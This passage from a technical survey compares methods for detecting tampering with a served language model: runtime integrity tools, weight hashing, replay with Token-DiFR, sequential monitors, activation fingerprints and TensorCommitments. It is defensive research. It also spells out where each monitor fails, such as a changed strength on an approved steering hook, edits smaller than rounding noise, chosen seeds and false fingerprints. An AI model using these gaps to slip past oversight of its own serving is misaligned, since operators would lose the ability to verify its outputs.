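WarpGuard also checks the execution path inside a kernel. A GPU may run thousands of threads at once, so keeping a separate log for each would be impractical. Threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and those in the same warp normally follow the same instructions. WarpGuard therefore makes one entry per warp, which reduces the size of the log by a factor of up to 32.

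The researchers reproduced a published attack that diverts a running GPU kernel, and WarpGuard detected the forbidden jump. They argued from WarpGuard's design that it would also detect swapped kernels and altered launch settings, but did not run similar tests for these. The prototype prints a summary for a person to inspect and does not yet check launches against the policy automatically.

The tests used NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with 8 GB of memory for robots and other devices. Checking the path at the level of whole functions slowed eight image-processing models by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9. Checking every block of instructions slowed them by a factor of 15.5 to 120. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code, so hardware support could reduce it. The researchers expect the design to work on servers too, but few commercial services could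 accept running at half speed. Checking only the launches would probably cause much less delay.

WarpGuard trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's runtime software, so it would not protect against an intruder who controlled those. It also does not cover GPU kernels compiled while the program runs, which can come from PyTorch, a framework that many model servers use. Its logs pass through GPU memory that the kernels under inspection can reach, so its guarantee is probabilistic, as Lindenmeier and colleagues acknowledge.

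WarpGuard might detect an activation edit if the edit needed a kernel that the policy did not allow. But steering works by adding a vector, which a model already does at every layer. Python code also reaches the GPU through compiled libraries, where many different lines of Python share one call site. An extra addition may therefore look like an ordinary one.

### Rechecking the weights

Checking a model's weights is simple in principle because they should not change between updates, but hashing a large file is slow. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that computing a standard hash of GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on the CPU. Some systems also load weights directly from disk into GPU memory, so the CPU never handles them.

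Sentry computes the digest on the GPU. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, digests many blocks at once, and combines the digests in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, the version that was usually fastest ran 11 to 269 times as fast as the main processor, with the largest gain on GPT2-XL. If that gain applies to the 26-second case, the GPU needed about a tenth of a second, or roughly 65 gigabytes per second at four bytes per weight.

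At that speed, a server could recheck its weights every few minutes. Sentry can also produce a digest for each layer, so an operator could spread the work out and see which layer had changed. Gan and Ghodsi designed it only to detect tampering before the weights reach GPU memory. They want a check every time a model loads, and cite an incident at ByteDance in which an intern sabotaged internal models. Repeating the check after loading would also detect changes in memory, provided nobody had tampered with the code that computes the digests.

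*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks weights without computing a digest of the whole model. It is for phones and similar devices, where a manufacturer wants to prevent a reseller from replacing the installed model. Before sale, the manufacturer adjusts the weights slightly to give each layer a watermark. When a layer receives certain secret test activations, its output contains a signature that only the holder of a key can read.

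The device runs the model normally, but every 100 tokens or so its TEE chooses a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory, and runs the secret test on them. A single wrong bit in the signature stops the model. In experiments on models with 1 to 15 billion weights, every watermarked layer passed and every ordinary layer failed. When the researchers retrained four of the 32 layers in a Llama model, those four failed. The checks added 8% to 9% to the time per token on average, while running the whole model inside the TEE added 473% to 626%.

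Because the TEE tests only some of the layers, a changed layer can escape for a while. If a model has L layers, somebody changes t of them, and the TEE tests k layers in each of r rounds, the probability of missing every change is:

P = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]ʳ

C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from L. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 36-layer model in which four layers have changed and the TEE tests four layers per round. One round misses the change with a probability of 0.61. A 1,000-token conversation has ten rounds, which lowers the probability of missing it to about 0.007. If only one layer has changed, the same formula gives 0.89 for one round, 0.70 for the three rounds in a 300-token answer, and 0.31 for ten rounds. The method is therefore much better at detecting a replaced model than a small change during a short answer.

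AttestLLM uses activations from stored tests, whereas an activation fingerprint would summarise those from the user's request. The TEE tests a copy of the layer, so a hook that alters activations between layers would not affect the test result. The system also monitors the memory that holds the model program and blocks the model if that memory changes. This might detect some code changes, but it relies on the operating system to identify the right memory.

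### An approved hook with different settings

The five tools differ in what they could detect on a model server:

| Tool | Changed code | Changed weights | Changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMA | Yes, in files that the policy covers; not later changes in memory | Yes, if the policy covers the weights file | No |
| PS-UIE | Yes, in compiled programs and libraries as they load; not in Python files | No | No |
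| WarpGuard | Yes, in precompiled GPU kernels | No | Only if the edit breaks a rule about kernels or launches |
| Sentry | No | Yes, whenever it runs | No |
| AttestLLM | Possibly, by monitoring memory | Yes, if it tests the changed layer and the watermark is damaged | No |

An operator could combine several of them and still miss an activation edit made by approved code. Suppose the sorting assistant's operator has approved a hook that computes h + αv. The hook's code is in the manifest, and the declared strength, α, is 0 for job applications. With the same activation and steering vector as in the earlier example, (2, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), the strength determines the answer:

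| Strength | Logits | Approve | Refer | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| 1 | (1, 2, 0) | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

The same instructions produce all three rows. PS-UIE would find the same code, and Sentry would find the same weights. WarpGuard would record the same GPU kernel, call site and launch settings, because α is part of the data the kernel processes. AttestLLM's watermarks would also be intact. IMA could detect a change to α only if α came from a file that the policy covered and the server reread it. The rootkit hp evaded Petroni and Hicks's monitor in much the same way, by changing data that approved code used.

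Lindenmeier and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that change only data inside the GPU. This is reasonable because every prompt produces different activations, and a checker that raised an alarm at each new value would be useless. A hook's settings are easier to check because there are few of them and the manifest can specify the allowed values.

Besides enforcing those limits, the serving code could write to a protected log, like PS-UIE's, a digest of the steering vector, its strength, the layers it affects, and whether the request overrode the defaults. A verifier would then compare these records with the manifest. The records are only as reliable as the code that writes them, so the operator still needs to check that code, including the Python files.

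If the server checks the settings when a request arrives and the hook reads them again at each layer, the settings may change between check and use. The hook should instead copy the settings once per request, and the server should check and record that copy.

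## Recomputing answers on a separate machine

If somebody raised the sorting assistant's steering strength from the declared 0 to 1, a trusted copy running at 0 would choose different words for some of the same applications. The operator can find these differences by replay, which means running recorded requests again on a trusted machine and comparing the results. The operator does not need to guess how or where an edit was made.

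For each request, the operator records the model's full input, its answer, the model version, the sampler settings and the random seed. The sampler generates all its random draws from the seed, so a trusted copy with the same seed should draw the same numbers. If the operator steers the model with an approved edit, the trusted copy has to apply that edit too. The recorded input needs its own check against the manifest, because if somebody has altered the system prompt, the trusted copy will receive the altered prompt and produce the same answer, and comparing the answers won't expose the change.

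### One pass over the whole answer

The obvious method, generating the answer again and comparing the two texts, breaks down at the first difference because the two runs are then continuing different sentences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one run that produces "the cat sat on" and another that produces "the cat sat beside".

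The verifier gives the trusted copy the prompt and the recorded answer together. The copy processes them in a single pass, as a model normally does with a prompt, and computes logits at every position. At each position, the verifier determines which token the copy would have chosen next and compares it with the recorded one. A difference at token 40 does not affect the comparison at token 41, because the copy predicts token 41 from the recorded text.

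This is also cheaper than generation, which takes about 500 passes for a 500-token answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that processing existing text this way often achieves three to five times the throughput of generating it. Replaying 1% of answers might then add 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing bill. A service with long prompts and one-word answers would save much less, since most of its work is reading the prompt.

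### Why correct runs differ

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model performs millions of long additions per token. The discrepancies are usually tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, one can change which token the model outputs.

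The order of additions varies mainly because the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, changes with traffic, and GPU software divides up its additions differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the common explanation, that GPU threads finish at unpredictable times, is mostly wrong for language models. A typical forward pass contains no addition whose order depends on which thread finishes first, and the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on a GPU, gives the same result down to the last bit.

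The type of chip and the software version also affect the order. Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation. They send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, and Karvonen and colleagues note that the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, suspect that a small rounding difference can also grow into a larger one by switching a token to another expert, but they tested only four models, too few to confirm it.

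Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on a large Qwen model. The lab used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so involves no random sampling, but the runs still produced 80 different outputs. A verifier that required identical text would have raised many false alarms.

### Making runs repeat exactly

Thinking Machines Lab also wrote batch-invariant GPU kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 runs of a smaller Qwen model with these kernels produced identical outputs. It reports a slowdown of about 61.5% at first and about 34% after the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving engine, adapted the kernels.

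Other estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing exact repeatability could force its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication took up to 36 times as long as the standard version. It avoids this by padding batches to the same shape, so that most of the ordinary fast kernels give repeatable results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels with negligible overhead when generating text. The slowdown seems to depend mostly on how much engineering a company is willing to do for its own model and chips.

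Both vLLM and SGLang now offer a repeatable mode, but an operator should test it before relying on it. *Vosti* (2026) varied the batch size, the splitting of long prompts, and the reuse of earlier results, and found mismatched logits in both modes. It also compared token-by-token generation with a verifier's single pass, which matters for replay because the original run uses the first method and the check uses the second. The serving system that *Vosti* introduces passed all 5,488 of the paper's bit-for-bit comparisons across seven models.

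Operators may not need special kernels if they keep better records. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified vLLM and another popular library on rented NVIDIA GPUs. The results were identical to the last bit when the chip type, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size were the same. They also matched across two physical cards of the same type. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, where Cankaya traced the mismatches to kernels that add numbers in whatever order threads finish. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator needs to log just one extra number per pass.

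Replay then gives a pass-or-fail result and would reveal even a very small activation edit, provided the operator has kept something more precise than text to compare, such as the log-probabilities and internal activations that Cankaya compared. The verifier would lose some of the speed advantage of checking an answer in a single pass, because with ordinary kernels a single pass rounds differently from generation. Cankaya's emulator, which runs on an ordinary processor, reproduced every bit of a full pass through a small Qwen model as computed on NVIDIA chips. It may also be useful because a reference with separately written software and no GPU is less likely to share a fault with the live servers.

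### Scoring a mismatch under a shared seed

Most operators cannot yet reproduce a computation bit for bit, so they need a way to tell rounding differences from more serious discrepancies. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, does this by measuring how close the trusted copy came to choosing the recorded token.

The method uses the way that vLLM and most modern engines sample. For every token i in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution, for instance by taking a random u between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u). It multiplies gᵢ by the temperature T, adds the result to the token's logit ℓᵢ, and picks the token with the highest total:

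zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

This is the Gumbel-Max trick, which selects each token with exactly its softmax probability at that temperature. The seed determines all the gᵢ.

The verifier regenerates the same random numbers, adds them to the trusted copy's logits, and finds the winner, t̂. If the recorded token is t*, the score is the difference between their totals:

δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

The score is zero when the tokens match. When they do not, it gives a lower limit on how far the server's logits differed from the trusted copy's. Let ℓ′ stand for the server's logits. The server chose t*, so on its own figures t* had at least as high a total as t̂:

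ℓ′(t*) + T·g(t*) ≥ ℓ′(t̂) + T·g(t̂)

Both machines used the same random numbers, so they cancel when this is combined with the formula for δ:

δ ≤ [ℓ(t̂) − ℓ(t*)] − [ℓ′(t̂) − ℓ′(t*)]

The right-hand side is the change in the gap between the two tokens' logits, so a score of 0.7 means that the gap changed by at least 0.7.

The sorting assistant shows the score at work. Its logits for "approve", "refer" and "reject" should be 2, 1 and 0, the edit changes them to 1, 2 and 0, and the temperature is 1:

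| Server | Random numbers | Trusted copy's totals | Server's totals | Recorded word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 0.2, 0.5, −0.3 | 2.2, 1.5, −0.3 | 1.2, 2.5, −0.3 | refer | 0.7 |
| Edited | 1.5, −0.4, 0.2 | 3.5, 0.6, 0.2 | 2.5, 1.6, 0.2 | approve | 0 |
| Correct, with "refer" at 1.02 through rounding | 0.10, 1.09, −0.3 | 2.10, 2.09, −0.3 | 2.10, 2.11, −0.3 | refer | 0.01 |

In the second row, the random numbers favour "approve" so strongly that the edit doesn't change the word chosen. Over many seeds, the edited assistant would choose a different word from the trusted copy about 45% of the time, so the chance that ten applications all match is about 0.3%.

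Each token in a longer answer reveals less, because grammar and context often leave only one likely word. When Karvonen and colleagues deliberately used the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens still matched. The verifier therefore averages the score over hundreds or thousands of tokens. It also caps very large scores, because a recorded token that the trusted copy's sampler would have excluded gets an infinite score.

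A simpler check, which needs no seed, measures how improbable the recorded tokens are under the trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues found that a dishonest provider could defeat it by adjusting the temperature, while Token-DiFR still detected the fault. Greedy decoding uses no random draws, so spot checks are easy because there is no seed to share. But a provider could run the correct model for greedy requests and something else for the rest, so checking ordinary traffic requires the seeds.

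### What Token-DiFR detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, in nine configurations each. One configuration was the reference, and four were correct but ran on different chips, divided the work between GPUs differently, or used other serving software. The other four each had one fault: weights compressed to 4 bits, a compressed cache of earlier results, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. They ran 2,000 prompts through each configuration. They describe this as about a million tokens each, but their detailed counts are roughly 400,000 to 800,000.

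By their summary, over 98% of tokens matched exactly between a correct provider and the verifier, with individual correct configurations ranging from 95% to almost 100%. A model heavily compressed to 4-bit weights still matched on 92% or 93% of tokens.

The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. A stricter version of the measure counts only performance at false-positive rates below 1%, and gives lower values:

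| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressed cache | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The complete failure in the last row came from pooling correct runs on two types of chip to decide what counted as normal, which made the normal range wide enough to include the small temperature change. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this fault. An operator checking its own service can arrange this match, but a customer comparing several providers usually cannot.

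Qwen3-30B-A3B also diverged from the reference in a supposedly correct configuration that used different serving software. The difference was about as large as with a compressed cache, and the researchers left those serving-software runs out of the main pool. They concluded that users have to decide how much difference to accept. An operator who accepts too much will miss small edits.

Averaging can hide an occasional fault. In another test, the sampler ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked one of the top two candidates at random. Averaging the scores failed to detect this on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers detected it perfectly from 10,000 tokens by keeping only the most extreme scores, roughly the top one in 10,000. Once the scores exist, calculating both statistics takes almost no extra computation.

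Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the reference, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the compressed weights it advertised. Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but both used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the difference. A high score shows that a service differs from the reference, but finding the cause takes further investigation.

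None of these faults was an activation edit, and neither Rinberg et al. nor Ortega-Fernandez et al. report testing replay on steering. I expect replay to detect many edits that noticeably change an answer, because it detected compression even though compression is designed to leave answers unchanged.

 How small an edit it can detect is unknown, though test edits on a private server could show this.

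### A separate verification server

Rinberg and colleagues describe how to build replay into a live service. They designed their system to stop an intruder from smuggling a model's weights out in ordinary-looking answers, but it flags any answer that differs from what the trusted copy would have produced.

1. The API server, which passes messages between users and the model, logs each input and answer with its seed, model release and code version.
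2. An isolated verification server picks a random sample of these records and replays them with trusted code.
3. Security staff review any large differences.

The live servers can keep their fast, complicated software, while the verification server runs slower, simpler software that people can inspect properly. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the system would slow the theft of weights at least 200-fold. That estimate concerns hidden data and is of little use for judging the chance of catching an activation edit.

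The design depends on several assumptions, which Rinberg and colleagues describe in detail. The verification server has to run its code correctly, so they suggest putting it in a TEE or having independent teams run several servers. People on the live side must not be able to predict which answers will be replayed, or they could tamper only with the others. The seeds must also come from a trusted source, because someone who could choose the seed could influence the answer without editing anything, and the replay would still match.

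The records must also be complete and accurate. The operator can keep one ledger of requests and answers and another of model releases, each organised as a Merkle tree, the structure Sentry uses for weights. As with a public release log, other systems can save the digests and use them to detect later changes to old records. This check cannot detect a record that was false from the start, so a machine outside the suspect server should write the records.

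Keeping these records conflicts with some privacy promises. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, requires stateless computation, which rules out storing users' requests for later replay. A service like that could replay its own test requests instead, as long as the live servers could not distinguish them from users' requests.

Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens for the large one to accept or reject. This is a practical obstacle to recomputing answers. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to replay the process by having the server also record how it arrived at each token, but did not test it.

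### How many answers to replay

Suppose a service gives a million answers a day, somebody has altered 0.1% of them, and the verification server replays a random 1%. Suppose also that it flags half the altered answers it replays. Each altered answer then has a chance of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of being caught. With m altered answers, the chance of catching at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.005)ᵐ

Here m is 1,000, so the chance of catching at least one altered answer is 99.3%, and the operator should expect to catch about five. If somebody alters only one answer in the million, the chance of catching it is 0.5%.

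With a false-positive rate of 1%, most flagged answers would be false alarms. The server replays 10,000 answers a day, nearly all of them correct, so it would raise about 100 false alarms alongside the five real catches. Replaying ten times as many answers would give about 50 catches and 1,000 false alarms, the same proportion. At 10,000 replays a day, lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave only about one false alarm a day, though the stricter threshold would probably miss more altered answers.

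Random sampling therefore suits tampering that affects many answers. To catch an edit aimed at one person or one kind of request, the operator should replay a larger share of the requests likely to be targeted. If the sorting assistant handles 2,000 applications a day among a million other requests, the operator could replay every application with a fifth of the effort of the daily sample. This would raise the chance of flagging a single altered application from 0.5% to 50%.

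### Adding up weak evidence

An alarm that tests each answer separately can miss a pattern across many answers. Three slightly odd answers in a row mean little, but 300 in a thousand may be significant. But an operator who checks the running total every day and raises an alarm whenever it seems high will eventually raise a false alarm by chance.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues solve this with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that the operator can check after every answer without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. Counting answers with a mismatched token would reveal little, because between 41% and 87% of correct answers, depending on the model, contained at least one. The researchers instead looked at how close the trusted copy's two leading tokens were at the mismatch, because rounding often reverses a near-tie but rarely overturns a wide lead.

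The monitor needs a trusted period in which to learn how often correct answers contain a mismatch despite a lead of a given size. It takes a cautious upper estimate of that rate, q. Evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by:

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The monitor sets the step size, λ, using only earlier answers.

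Suppose q is 0.10 and λ stays at 2. Each answer with a wide-lead mismatch multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and each answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. If the server is correct and 10% of answers have such a mismatch, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If an edit raises the rate to 40%, ten answers with four mismatches bring the evidence to about 16, and twenty answers with eight bring it to about 260.

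The alarm goes off at 200. By Ville's inequality, a quantity like this, which starts at 1 and does not grow on average, has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that q is too low, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%. Their monitor tracks seven of these quantities, for leads of different sizes, and averages them.

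The tests covered four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and used 1,000 resampled streams of 250 answers for each setting. The monitor never raised a false alarm, while a rule that raised an alarm at the first highly suspicious token did so on nearly every stream of correct answers. The monitor detected the weaker of two simulated intruders on every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It did much worse when the deliberate changes resembled rounding differences, and on the two mixture-of-experts models it detected almost none of those changes within 250 answers.

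The guarantee holds only while the model, the serving stack and the mix of prompts stay as they were in the trusted period. A software update may require new calibration, and, as with Copilot's digests, the server has to be clean during that calibration. The monitor also needs a sustained change to detect tampering. If an edit affects one answer in a thousand, the rate in the example rises from 10% to at most 10.09%, which is too little for evidence to build up. Running a separate monitor for each customer or type of request would help, but the allowed false alarms would have to be divided among the monitors.

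### Edits that replay would miss

Replay fails if the trusted copy has the same compromise as the live server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest falling back on a version of the code from before the intrusion, if the operator knows when it began. Replay also fails if the log contains a different answer from the one the user received. The user's own copy would expose this, but only if someone compared it with the log.

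Customers of a closed model cannot run a replay themselves because they do not have the weights. They have to rely on the provider or an auditor with access.

Comparing texts cannot detect an edit that changes no tokens in an answer, but Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed activations, could. Such an edit does no harm to that answer, but it may change a word in another answer. Suppose somebody moves the sorting assistant's logits slightly, from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.95, 1.05 and 0. The probability of "approve" falls from 0.665 to 0.646, or about 2,000 fewer approvals in every 100,000 applications. Yet the edited assistant would disagree with the trusted copy on only about 2% of applications, and no disagreement could score above 0.1. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, correct runs of the two smaller models exceeded that score on about one token in a thousand.

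Whether the operator notices the edit depends on which mismatches it counts. If rounding alone caused mismatches on 1% of applications, 1,000 replayed applications would contain about 10 mismatches without the edit and about 30 with it, which is a clear difference. But if the operator counted mismatches across the whole service, with 10,000 replayed answers of 500 tokens each, rounding would cause about 50,000 mismatches at a rate of 1% of tokens, and the operator would not notice the 20 added by the edit.

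## Activation fingerprints and cryptographic proofs

A verifier that compares only words misses most of the evidence of the small edit to the sorting assistant. The edited assistant and the trusted copy choose the same word for about 98% of applications, and each match provides almost no evidence. But the edit changes the final activation from (2, 1, 0) to (1.95, 1.05, 0) every time, whichever word the sampler draws.

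An activation fingerprint is a short summary of the model's activations that the server computes while it answers. An operator can store it in place of the full activations, which would take hundreds of megabytes for a long answer. The verifier runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model, computes its own fingerprint and compares the two. The verifier needs the model's weights, as in replay, but not the sampler's random seed.

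### TOPLOC's largest values

*TOPLOC* (2025) introduced one of the best-known fingerprints. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the server records the values and positions of the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer, just before the logits.

To save space, the server turns these pairs into a polynomial. For example, the line 2 + 3x gives 5 at position 1 and 14 at position 4, so the server can store the coefficients 2 and 3 instead of all four numbers. The verifier finds the largest values in its own run, evaluates the polynomial at their positions, and checks that the results are close to its own values. A fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. Storing a whole layer of 4,096 two-byte numbers for each token would take about 262 kilobytes, roughly a thousand times as much.

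*TOPLOC* reports detecting changes to the model, the prompt and the numerical precision with 100% accuracy and no false positives. But Karvonen and colleagues later found that its single threshold for all models missed small deviations such as quantisation, which compresses a model's numbers. The threshold was too crude to use the information in the fingerprint, since a classifier they trained on the same kind of fingerprint detected 4-bit weights from a handful of tokens.

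TOPLOC has also worked outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained partly on answers from computers run by contributors the developers had no reason to trust. Validators could check the fingerprints up to 100 times as fast as the computers had generated the answers. Contributors did not know which answers would be checked, and they received a penalty instead of a reward if an answer failed.

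### Activation-DiFR's random projection

Activation-DiFR, the companion to Token-DiFR, summarises the whole activation instead of its largest values. Let a be the list of D activations at one token. The server multiplies it by a random matrix P, which has D columns but only k rows:

f = Pa

The fingerprint f has just k numbers. The verifier generates the same P from a shared seed, computes f̂ from its own activations, and measures the straight-line distance between the two fingerprints:

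d = ‖f − f̂‖₂

Suppose the two rows of P are (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). For the sorting assistant's correct activation, (2, 1, 0), the first row gives (4 − 1 + 0)/3 = 1 and the second gives (−2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 0.

| Run | Activation | Fingerprint | Distance from the trusted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Correct server, with rounding | (2.001, 0.999, 0.001) | (1.0017, −0.0003) | 0.0017 |
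| Edited server | (1.95, 1.05, 0) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.0707 |

The edit moves the fingerprint about 40 times as far as rounding does, and it does so on every application.

Reducing three numbers to two loses information. With this P, a change in the direction (2, 2, −1) would not alter the fingerprint. The fingerprints in the experiments lose far more, since they reduce thousands of activations to between 2 and 32 numbers. They can still work because, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection approximately preserves the relative distances between lists of numbers. The approximation is rough when k is small, so it helps to combine several tokens and to use a new projection for each request.

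Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from 2 tokens, compared with 300 for Token-DiFR. Under their stricter measure, detecting it in Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 4 tokens, and detecting that model's compressed cache typically took 16 to 20.

The harder cases also need larger fingerprints. The researchers calculated the fewest bytes per token that would detect the compressed cache with an AUC of at least 0.999 on the stricter measure:

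| Model and chips | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, provider and verifier on the same type of chip | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same type of chip | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different types of chip | 7.25 | 32 |

Fingerprints can average less than one byte per token because the server fingerprints only some of the tokens. A service that gives a million 500-token answers a day would produce about 155 megabytes of fingerprints daily at 0.31 bytes per token, and about 3.6 gigabytes at 7.25 bytes. Even the larger amount is easy to store, so storage matters less than matching the verifier's chips to the server's.

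None of these experiments involved steering. But an activation edit can change a model's choice of words only by changing the last layer's activations, so a fingerprint taken there has a good chance of detecting it. That includes a change to the strength of an approved hook, which the runtime tools in the table of five would mostly miss. A fingerprint of the last layer can't detect changes to the logits or the sampler, because they happen after it.

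### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

A more basic weakness is that a matching fingerprint does not prove that the correct model generated the text. The verifier checks whether the correct model would produce the same activations when processing the text, but that model can process any text, including text it would never have written. Karvonen and colleagues call a fingerprint a proof of "reconstructability" rather than of "generation authenticity".

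They consider this acceptable when the suspect is a provider trying to save money. A provider that secretly runs a compressed model would also have to run the full model to get valid fingerprints, which would cancel the saving. The argument is much weaker for tampering, because someone who wants to change a model's output is not trying to save computing time and may be willing to run an extra pass.

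One remedy is to check the sampling too. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both of their methods for critical applications. Activation-DiFR checks that the activations fit the text, and Token-DiFR checks that the correct model would have drawn that text from the shared seed. *INTELLECT-2* similarly checks computation, sampling and data separately. If an answer passes both DiFR checks, it is very close to what the declared model would have generated, regardless of how the server produced it. But if the fingerprint itself is false, the verifier can rely only on the text, and Token-DiFR had difficulty detecting edits as small as the one to the sorting assistant.

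The operator also needs evidence that the fingerprint came from the live run. It can put the fingerprinting code in the measured image of a confidential virtual machine, so that attestation covers the code that reads the activations and writes the record. The record should go to another machine before anyone chooses which answers to check. The fingerprint then reveals changes in data that a launch measurement cannot cover. The operator still needs the runtime checks in case somebody replaces the fingerprinting code after launch.

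### TensorCommitments

A fingerprint of the last layer also reveals little about where a fault began. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, first released in February 2026) proposes recording the activations after every layer and rechecking a few. It uses a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes a large set of numbers without revealing them. The server can later reveal one number and prove it was in the set, but it cannot substitute another.

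1. The server answers the request and keeps the activations in the residual stream after each layer.
2. It fits a polynomial to them, computes a commitment from the polynomial, and publishes a 48-byte value called the root with the answer.
3. Only then does the verifier choose which layers and which numbers to check.
4. The server discloses those numbers and the inputs from which the layer computed them, with proofs that they match the root.
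5. The verifier recomputes each number from the inputs and the model's weights, and accepts it if the difference is within a set tolerance.

The polynomial has one variable for each dimension of the activations, such as layer and position, mainly for speed. In a test with 4,096 numbers, using two variables instead of one reduced the time to fit the polynomial from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds.

An activation edit should show up as an error at one layer. If a hook adds a vector to the output of layer 13, the committed output differs from what layer 13 would compute from its committed input. Layer 14 then processes the edited activations correctly, so it passes. The chance of catching such an error is at least:

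P = p[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

Here p is the chance that the verifier selects the affected layer, ρ is the share of that layer's numbers that are wrong by more than the tolerance, and k is how many of the layer's numbers the verifier checks. The formula ignores the negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography. If p is 0.25, ρ is 0.3 and k is 10, the formula gives 0.24. Checking more numbers in each layer could raise this only to 0.25, so the verifier should use any extra effort to check more layers.

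Baser and colleagues measured the overhead with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that took 10.165 seconds to generate 512 tokens. The commitment and proofs added 98.6 milliseconds on the server, or 0.97%. Verification took about 12 milliseconds without a GPU. The two sides exchanged 880 bytes per answer, plus the data for recomputing the selected numbers. On three newer models, the server's overhead was between 0.39% and 0.93%.

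The method detected 96% of the attacks in the main comparison, against 83% for TOPLOC. A separate test covered three ways in which a provider might cut costs:

| Fault | TensorCommitments | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified approximations of some weights | 92% | 73% |
| Skipped layers | 99% | 97% |
| 4-bit arithmetic reported as 16-bit | 90% | 62% |

Some of TOPLOC's disadvantage probably comes from its fixed thresholds, since the classifier that Karvonen and colleagues trained did much better on quantisation. An operator would also want to know how many correct runs each method flags at the same settings. The threat model includes altered activations, but Baser and colleagues describe their noise test mainly as a change to the weights and give no separate detection rate for edited activations.

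The verifier's choice of layers involves a trade-off. The researchers ranked layers by how much disturbing them is likely to affect the answer, and tested the method against an attacker who knew the ranking. When the verifier always checked the top-ranked layers, only 3.98% of attacks both escaped detection and changed the output, but changes to the other layers could never be detected. When it chose layers at random, the figure was 10.62%. An even mixture of the two policies lowered it to 5.38% and still gave every layer some chance of being checked. Some random checking seems worth keeping for activation edits, whose effects may not follow a ranking based on weights.

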